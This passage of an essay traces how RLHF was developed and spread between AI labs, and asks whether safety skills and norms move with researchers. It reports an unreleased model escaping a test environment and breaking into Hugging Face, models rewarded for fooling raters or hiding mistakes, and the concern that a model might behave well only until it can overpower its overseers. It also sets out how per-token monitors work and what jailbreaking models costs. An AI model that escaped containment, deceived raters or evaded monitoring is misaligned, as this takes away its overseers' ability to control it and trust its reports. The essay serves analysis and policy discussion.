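where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*. With scores of 2 and 0, that is 88%. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For each answer, training tries to maximise

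score − *β* × log(new probability / old probability),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The mathematically ideal result is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/*β*).

The penalty matters because the reward model makes mistakes. Say the original model gives a clear answer 20% of the time, a rambling one 79% of the time and a confident but wrong one 1% of the time. The clear answer scores 2 and the rambling one 0. But raters have sometimes fallen for a confident tone, so the wrong answer scores 3. The formula then gives:

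| Penalty, *β* | Clear | Rambling | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 27% | under 1% | 73% |

Some optimisation helps a lot, but too much mostly produces answers that fool people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a similar trade-off in a real model, which earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text when it was allowed to move further from its starting point.

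### From video games to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 after a PhD in learning theory and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to a podcast interview by Daniel Filan. He had first written about the idea behind RLHF in 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use human feedback from the start.

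The project became *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano and Amodei wrote with Jan Leike, Shane Legg and others at DeepMind. Raters watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the clip closer to what they wanted. In under an hour, one person taught the robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. Raters could give 5,000 labels in about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and made the objection about expense much less convincing.

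Leike and his DeepMind colleagues developed the idea further in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed that AI systems trained this way could help people judge tasks too difficult to judge alone.

At OpenAI, Christiano had already tried the method in 2017 on a pre-transformer type of language model, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, was more convinced that language was the right place to study it, and in 2018 he started a larger team. In its 2019 paper, the team used about 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue stories in a more positive or more descriptive style. Raters preferred the positive continuations to those from a model trained against an automatic measure of sentiment. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what the paper called "smart copiers",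 which copied whole sentences from the source.

Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. In 2020 the team published a second attempt at summaries, this time of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. Christiano thought the method now seemed ready for production.

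Ryan Lowe led the work to apply RLHF to OpenAI's products, which produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

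These are real improvements in safety, at least of the everyday sort, but RLHF also let a company get a better product from a model about a hundredth the size. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a comment from the time, noted that even "purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

ChatGPT began as a separate project from InstructGPT. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its creation, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024 that his team had built a system that browsed the web to answer questions, and realised that the next version should hold a conversation. They started from GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. Conversation also turned out to be easier for raters to judge than a vague task like "complete this text helpfully", because people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. The team eventually mixed its conversations with the InstructGPT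 data, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### How the method reached other labs

By then, most of the central people had moved at least once:

| Researcher | Move | What followed at the new employer |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI to DeepMind, October 2019 | DeepMind described two systems trained with RLHF in 2022, GopherCite and Sparrow; Irving co-wrote both papers |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI to Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021 | Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022 and released Claude in March 2023 |
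| Paul Christiano | OpenAI to the non-profit Alignment Research Center, 2021 | Theoretical research on alignment |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind to OpenAI, early 2021; OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI released InstructGPT in 2022; Anthropic already used RLHF when he arrived |
| John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic, August 2024, and on to Thinking Machines, February 2025 | Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models |

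Irving and Christiano both moved to government AI safety institutes in 2024, Irving in Britain and Christiano in the United States. Christiano said in *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, that he had left OpenAI largely to work on more theoretical problems. His departure therefore took his RLHF experience out of the frontier labs for a while.

RLHF spread through joint research and publication as well as hiring. DeepMind didn't need to recruit anyone to learn the basic idea, because its own staff had co-written the 2017 paper. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used, was published in a separate 2017 paper by Schulman and colleagues. With the 2019 paper, OpenAI released code for training the reward model and the language model, along with some smaller trained models and some of the human labels. In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of its own comparisons.

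The dates suggest that the movement of researchers between labs still mattered. DeepMind published its GopherCite paper in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper, and Anthropic published the paper on its assistant in April. Neither lab could have built its system in the few weeks after reading about InstructGPT. Both had staff who had worked on the earlier language experiments at OpenAI, and they probably brought more practical knowledge than theory. Schulman says that people who do well at this kind of research understand the whole process, from the algorithms to the instructions for raters, and a paper has little room for all of that.

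Meta, which hired none of the five, provides a rough comparison. It collected more than a million comparisons and released Llama 2, its first major model trained with RLHF, in July 2023, about fifteen months after Anthropic's paper. Fifteen months is probably too high an estimate of the time experienced staff saved, because Meta may not have been in a hurry before ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. Meta's timing is also of little use for judging the effect at DeepMind, where Irving moved two and a half years before GopherCite.

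After that, published work made experience with the original method less necessary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the ideal result described above, in which each answer's new probability depends on its old probability and its score. Rearranged, the formula gives the score from the two probabilities, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a question and so cancels when two answers are compared. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the raters' choices, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the paper's experiments on summaries and short dialogues, this worked as well as RLHF or better and was much simpler to run. A university group with a public dataset could now do most of what had taken Irving a team and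 a year of engineering.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Its analysts could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster. Microsoft put a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February, and Google hurried to release its own. Elon Musk, who had complained that OpenAI's safeguards against offensive text were making ChatGPT "woke", approached researchers about starting a lab to build an alternative. A product of safety training thus helped provoke a new competitor that promised less of it.

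Christiano published his defence of the RLHF work that same January. He argued that somebody had to get this simple method working before harder alignment research could be done, because more ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges, also train a model on scarce human judgements. He also thought that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that in the meantime training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

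In a footnote he added in response to readers' comments, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including his part in early language model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called both figures wild guesses, though they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

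Among the comments he was responding to were those of Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka disputed the claim that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, and argued that it was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited ChatGPT with an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the work soon. Years had passed since GPT-3, and among labs focused on capabilities only Anthropic had built its own RLHF pipeline, with many of the same people. (Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was two and a half years, which helps his case.)

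Habryka was wrong that Anthropic was the only other lab, because DeepMind had published both GopherCite and Sparrow by then. But Irving had worked on both, so DeepMind is hardly an independent example. Christiano pointed to Schulman, who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept that example either, because Schulman also cared about safety and, Habryka guessed, would not have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial products. Llama 2, which came out later that year, supports Christiano's claim that RLHF would have spread once it was profitable, but it can't show that anyone would have invented it on the same schedule.

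The dispute over the $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all AI investment, including research inside Google and Microsoft, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He guessed that successful products explained $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation from year to year, so ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20% of that to reach $10 billion. Christiano had thought Habryka meant something narrower. Once they cleared this up, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2% to 5%.

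Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the ChatGPT release had sped up powerful AI. Christiano estimated that without it, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought that the money following ChatGPT would go more directly into building general AI than the average dollar of AI investment, perhaps three to five times as effectively. He also saw some chance that the race between the big companies had made a much larger difference. He worried about the number of companies in the race, because he expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing labs and harder to regulate.

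All these estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his numbers. Christiano's estimate of a few days is only for his own contribution, so the two sides disagreed more about ChatGPT's importance than about any one researcher's.

Part of any acceleration may also cancel out later. Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that if the world slowed AI down by a year, it would probably lose half to two thirds of that delay afterwards, as researchers picked up the easy improvements they had missed. If the same applies to speeding up, Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks shrink to roughly three to eight. ChatGPT also got governments discussing AI earlier. Christiano still guessed that the attention it received had done more harm than good, though much less harm than the same amount of general acceleration.

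Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thinks that Christiano only partly faced up to the problem. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He argues that few customers, investors or governments would have wanted ChatGPT if it had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to say terrible things. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) extends the criticism to much of the alignment work that followed. He does not oppose such work, however, because he thinks researchers learn most from real systems and may have no other way to learn how to build safe ones.

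Nielsen is probably right about the direction of the effect, and Christiano accepts that alignment makes AI more useful and so contributes to its other harms. They disagree about the size of the effect, which depends largely on what OpenAI could have sold without RLHF.

### Would supervised training have done as well?

OpenAI's own products offered a partial test of RLHF's effect. Its text-davinci-002 model was trained to imitate human demonstrations and the outputs that raters liked best, while text-davinci-003, from November 2022, used full RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, and that ChatGPT's success owed more to its free, simple chat window and to a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. Another commenter pointed out that developers had already had access to a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and it had caused little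 excitement. But a third had tried davinci-002 in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two davinci models, so the difference between them may not be due to RLHF alone.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, began threatening and insulting its users, which gave Habryka a new argument. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot too erratic to sell. Branwen added that average scores on tame tests could easily miss how a chatbot would perform with hostile users. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because its training method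 is a guess.

Schulman's later account is more useful because he built ChatGPT and knew what the alternatives could do. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own outputs, rather than a single round of training on human-written answers. He said this process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. His account supports Christiano's view that a company could have had a good chatbot without RLHF, but also Habryka's view that the substitute would have taken real work. RLHF probably saved some months of engineering at a company that had already spent years getting its language models to that point.

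There may have been a larger speedup that neither of them estimated in weeks. In a later conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei said that the whole reason for scaling up language models at OpenAI had been that the small ones weren't smart enough to do RLHF on. His co-founder Chris Olah added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take it seriously. That scaling work led to GPT-3. Habryka thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased AI investment more than ChatGPT did. Christiano thought the best argument against his group's work was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all. If Amodei's account is accurate, scaling up models to test RLHF sped up AI more than RLHF itself did.

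Christiano also conceded that some of the work could have waited. He had expected debate and similar techniques to become interesting with models of a few billion parameters, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have worked on other problems until the models were ready.

### How much was due to researchers moving?

Researchers changing labs contributed very little to ChatGPT's effect on competition. OpenAI built ChatGPT, and Christiano, Irving and Amodei had made RLHF work on language there. Leike's arrival in 2021 may have helped with InstructGPT, but the other three had left by then. If everyone had stayed where they were in 2018, OpenAI would have had more RLHF experts in 2022 and might have launched a chatbot sooner.

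The spin-off may also have affected the timing by giving OpenAI a competitor. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. If the report is right, Anthropic hastened ChatGPT without teaching OpenAI anything or releasing a product, much as the race models would predict. ChatGPT probably came out only months earlier as a result, at most, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, when Christiano thinks the public would have noticed the technology anyway.

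The moves gave Anthropic, and perhaps DeepMind, a working RLHF system earlier than papers alone would have. Judging by the comparison with Meta, this head start was about a year or less. It brought forward Anthropic's research on making a model both helpful and harmless, and DeepMind's on getting a chatbot, Sparrow, to follow explicit rules. People who deliberately tried to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded only 8% of the time. The head start also put another strong chatbot on the market in March 2023.

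One commenter told Christiano that if RLHF was inevitable, his work must have been neutral. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. His answer is fair, but it applies to the acceleration as well as to the alignment research.

RLHF also spread unusually easily for a safety method, because customers liked the results. Even labs with no particular interest in catastrophic risk adopted it. Tests that delay a release and monitors that use up computing power don't appeal to customers in this way, and a paper describing them may not persuade any lab to adopt them. Their adoption probably depends much more on whether people who believe in them work at the lab.

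### RLHF as a safety method in 2026

Labs now routinely use RLHF and its simpler descendants to make chatbots, usually along with feedback from AI models and reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. No frontier lab has to hire one of the pioneers of RLHF to use it. But as protection against catastrophe, it has the same weakness as in the blue sky example, because it rewards what raters approve of. Raters can judge a short explanation fairly well, but they do much worse with a long piece of research or thousands of lines of code, where they may not see a mistake and a model can be rewarded for hiding it.

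More feedback doesn't necessarily fix this. Christiano thinks it is plausible, but not certain, that AI systems trained to get high ratings will sometimes learn to behave well only until they can overpower the people rating them. In training, such a model would earn the same scores as a trustworthy one. He wants researchers to create small versions of this problem in the laboratory while models are still weak enough to study safely.

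RLHF would have other limits even if raters never made mistakes. People disagree about what they want, and a single score hides the disagreement. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train the good behaviour away, which Nielsen notes is far easier than putting it in. Schulman said in 2024 that developers would have to think about RLHF "in a much different way" for higher-stakes uses, and that current methods might not be sufficient.

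A lab can run RLHF very well and still be unprepared for the most dangerous models. The skills needed to find what raters miss are now scarcer: testing whether a model behaves differently when nothing in its input suggests it is being monitored, using other models to check its work, and deciding what evidence would justify holding back a release.

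## Do safety skills and norms survive a move?

A lab can know how to run a safety check and still not run it. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI already had tools for monitoring its models, but it wasn't using them on this one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A researcher who changes labs can bring the skill of building a monitor much more easily than the norm of using it on every model, including models nobody is worried about.

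An experienced tester could probably teach a small team at a new lab to run dangerous-capability evaluations within months. These evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For biological weapons, testers might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure and compare its answer with an expert's. They also have to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by giving it tools and extra attempts, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe.

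The response to a bad result depends on colleagues and managers, and results are often unclear. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such trials finish. Someone has to decide whether an unclear result justifies expensive safeguards, and in May 2025 Anthropic turned them on despite the uncertainty.

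OpenAI's new rules after the breach rely on both technical skill and a norm. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. A recruit could rebuild the detectors at another lab, but that lab would have to grant the authority to stop a colleague's training run.

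The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain why norms often don't survive a move. Suppose five people attend a release meeting, and each will object to a rushed release only if enough others already have. The first person will object alone, the second needs one other person to have objected, the third needs two, the fourth three and the fifth four. The first person objects, then the second, and soon all five have. If the first person leaves for another lab, nobody at the old lab objects, although the other four still hold the same opinions.

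Suppose that two of the four people in the meeting at the new lab will object to a release only if at least two others do, and the other two only if at least three others do. The newcomer objects alone, and the release goes ahead. If two objectors had moved together, the first pair would have joined them, and then the second pair would have too. The numbers are invented, but they show how one departure can end a norm at one lab without starting it at another, and why people who leave together have a better chance of bringing the norm with them.

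### Similar founders, different records

The latest independent comparison of labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The testing column below gives each company's grade for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and external testing.

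| Lab | Where its founders had worked | Published framework | Testing | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Since 2023 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Google, in part | Since 2023 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | No frontier lab | Since 2024 | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta | No frontier lab, but it hired from several in 2025 | Since 2025 | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No frontier lab | None | F | D- (0.88) |
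| Alibaba Cloud | No frontier lab | None | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | OpenAI, Google and DeepMind | Since 2025 | D- | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No frontier lab | None | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | None | F | F (0.33) |

The three clear spin-offs came first, seventh and last, a wider spread than we would expect if new labs simply inherited their founders' old habits. Their average score is 1.21, hardly better than the 1.11 of the five labs whose founders had not worked at a frontier lab. Two of those five, both Chinese companies, did better than xAI and Mistral.

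The index partly measures how much a company discloses. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one for whether the company answered the institute's survey. xAI and Mistral did not answer it. Mistral might also argue that its models are too far behind the frontier to need elaborate tests. xAI can't make that argument, because Grok 4 briefly led the field in 2025. The reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

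A more direct test gives a similar result for xAI. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300. Google certainly employs people who could build better defences, and FAR.AI based its proposed minimum standard entirely on defences that other developers already use. Google's poor result is therefore more likely due to its priorities than to a lack of skill, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was also older than the two models that resisted.

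A founder's last employer may be too crude a guide to the safety norms a new lab inherits. Anthropic's founders included people who had worked together on safety at OpenAI and left partly because they disagreed with its leaders. Anthropic may have inherited a great deal from that group and very little from OpenAI as a company. Mistral's founders came from ordinary research teams, and the index's reviewers say Mistral's leaders downplay and at times dismiss frontier risk.

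The comparison would be more useful if the institute had also graded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both started by people from OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence put safety in its name and founding promise, but outsiders can't observe how strong its safety norm is until it has a model it could release and a commercial reason to hurry.

Selection could explain much of Anthropic's record. If careful researchers choose a careful lab, that lab will look better without having made anyone more careful, and the labs they left will look worse. When many people move, labs should become more alike if people carry norms with them, but grow apart if people choose labs that match their existing views.

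The grade changes in the first half of 2026 fit sorting a little better. Labs hired heavily between the winter and summer editions of the index. Over that period, Anthropic stayed at C+ while OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell, and only Meta rose. But six months is a short time, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a lab's grade could fall without any change in its conduct.

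People also adapt to the lab they join. A 2023 career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, suggested that a good employee can become part of an organisation's "conscience" but probably won't influence many specific decisions without being senior. It also passed on a warning from experts that new staff may come to care less about safety just because their colleagues care less, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them before. A careful recruit may therefore not pass on any safety skills or norms to a careless lab.

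### Did Meta become more careful after its hires?

Meta is the best available case of a lab that took in many outsiders at once. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, before that summer's hiring spree, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By the summer of 2026, Meta had added provisions on loss of control and more detail on how it identifies threats. The company rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, and its grade rose from D to D+.

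Meta's policy did change after the hires, but legal deadlines are a simpler explanation. SB 53, the Californian law that requires large developers to publish a framework, took effect in January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Most of Meta's famous recruits were experts in making models more capable, and no published account credits them with the new policy.

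Other changes at Meta suggest the opposite. The institute lists it among the labs that weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. The reviewers also criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. A recruit who learned to object openly at another lab would struggle to pass on that habit at Meta. Overall, Meta seems to have improved its documents because the law required it to, while spending money to get better models. No public evidence shows that its new staff have made it delay a release.

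### How frontier safety frameworks spread

The frontier safety framework began with people who had moved, mostly out of the labs. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In 2023, METR developed the idea that a developer should commit in advance to particular safeguards if its models reached particular abilities. Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI staff, published the first such policy that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy.

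Once a model could give meaningful help with a biological weapon, for example, the policy required Anthropic to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company says this requirement pushed it to build more accurate filters for dangerous requests. The policy helped because a safety researcher's skill at building filters isn't enough to get everyone else to cooperate. Engineers have to run the filters cheaply, other staff have to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions get blocked, and cloud companies that resell the model have to apply the same rules.

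OpenAI announced a Preparedness team in October 2023 and published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both companies followed its example, and the timing makes that plausible, especially for OpenAI. No publicly known hire from Anthropic explains either framework. Anthropic's policy was public, so competitors could read it, and they had other reasons to act. For example, before its first AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies.

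Governments account for more of the later spread of safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done so. By early 2026, eleven companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Nine of the twelve therefore published after Seoul. Several, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, did so in February 2025, around the Paris summit that served as the deadline, and hiring doesn't produce that sort of clustering.

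Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed the promise in Seoul, but two years later the institute still found no framework from either. Mistral's founders had as good a chance as anyone to learn how a leading lab approaches risk, but neither their background nor a public pledge was enough.

Laws then made part of the norm compulsory. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a second document to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. Governments have also delayed releases directly, which they can do regardless of who works at the lab. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch. In *AISN #77*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government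 had asked for time to assess it.

Labs can also copy each other in weakening their safety commitments. METR's original proposal already allowed a company to continue if less careful rivals were rushing ahead. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made its precautions partly conditional on what other developers did. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

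Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. In return, it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases.

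Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. His move shows that someone who brings a safety policy to a lab may also have the influence to loosen it. People disagree about whether the change was backsliding or a sensible correction. GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place promises it wouldn't fulfil, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse. By July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause even if other labs did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

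People who changed jobs were therefore essential at the start, when a few former OpenAI staff designed and implemented the policy. After that, imitation, summits and law spread the written frameworks to more labs than hiring did. METR's role also suggests that a safety researcher who leaves for a non-profit can do more good than one who joins a competitor, because several labs can use the results. This fits the earlier toy calculation, in which a safety method reduced risk more reliably when every lab had it.

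### What the old lab loses

OpenAI lost several of the people who had developed RLHF when Anthropic's founders left in 2020 and 2021, but it rebuilt much of the skill fairly quickly. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead alignment research, and InstructGPT came out a year later. OpenAI then held GPT-4 back for about seven months after training it, and let outside testers, including the team that became METR, check it for dangerous abilities.

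This suggests that a rich lab can replace safety specialists as long as others want to join it, but it doesn't show that the departures were harmless. OpenAI also rushed to launch ChatGPT during those months, reportedly because of Anthropic. Nobody knows whether the people who had left would have argued against the launch, or whether they would have won the argument.

The second large loss went worse. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported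 that month that the team had never received the promised share.

The norm had therefore weakened before the people left, and their departure was as much a result of that as a cause. If they had stayed, OpenAI's safety team would still not have had enough chips. At Anthropic, Leike started a team to work on much the same problems, including how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment work at OpenAI, soon followed him.

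OpenAI showed signs of damage after losing two well-known groups of safety researchers, but the signs are ambiguous. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes got only days to examine new models, when they had once had months. Testing would be expected to get shorter if the people who insisted on longer tests had left, but competition had also increased, and the newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to release quickly. OpenAI still came second in the 2026 index, so the departures did not reduce it to xAI's level.

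OpenAI's safety staff changed again in the summer of 2026. In July its head of safety was reportedly leaving, and a single executive would take charge of both research and safety, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that neither side disputes that different people are now responsible for different dangers.

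A few weeks later OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It had also found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September. The written threshold seems to have influenced the company even while the team responsible for it was being reorganised. However, one of OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, which made it unusually easy to argue for caution.

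### Safety leads hired from a rival

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI had reassigned an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024 and was still advertising the job at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The hire is a good test of whether a senior person can bring safety standards from one lab to a rival.

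Four months later, the index's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and more outside testing. But OpenAI had been doing both before February, and its overall grade fell in the same edition. That summer an unmonitored model broke into Hugging Face, and in August the company denied that it had disbanded the team Scandinaro had come to lead. The stricter monitoring came after the breach, and OpenAI has not said what part Scandinaro played in introducing it.

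The post also gives whoever holds it limited power. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the tests and recommends whether a model is safe enough to release, but the company's leaders decide. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. Unless that changes, a safety lead from Anthropic can give Altman better evidence but can't make him act on it.

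Moves in the opposite direction are even harder to judge. Leike joined a lab that already had a safety framework and many of his former colleagues, so he probably found it easier to work there but changed the lab less. By the reasoning about where an extra specialist does the most good, he might have reduced risk more at a lab like xAI. But a single specialist there could easily have become the lone objector in Granovetter's model.

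### Conduct that travelled in finance and nuclear power

Nobody has measured how norms spread between AI labs, but economists have done so for American financial advisers, whose employment and misconduct records are public. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as putting clients into unsuitable investments. About half of the offenders lost their jobs afterwards, but many found new ones in the industry. They typically joined firms where misconduct was already more common, so the selection problem applies here too.

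Dimmock, Gerken and Graham avoided that problem in *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018) by studying mergers, which give advisers new colleagues they didn't choose. They compared advisers in different branches of the same merged firm, some of whom had gained colleagues with a record of misconduct. Those advisers were about 37% more likely than the others to commit misconduct themselves. Each case of misconduct led, on average, to another 0.59 cases through its influence on co-workers.

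This is the best evidence that conduct passes from person to person, rather than just reflecting who works where. Applying it to AI labs requires some caution. The study followed bad conduct, and good conduct may not spread as easily, because breaking a rule usually benefits the person who breaks it, while being cautious often means giving something up. An adviser can also cheat a client alone, but delaying a frontier model requires a whole company to agree. Individual habits, such as reporting or omitting a worrying test result, most closely match the conduct in the study. A lab that hires many people from a careless rival might pick up careless reporting without any change in its written policy.

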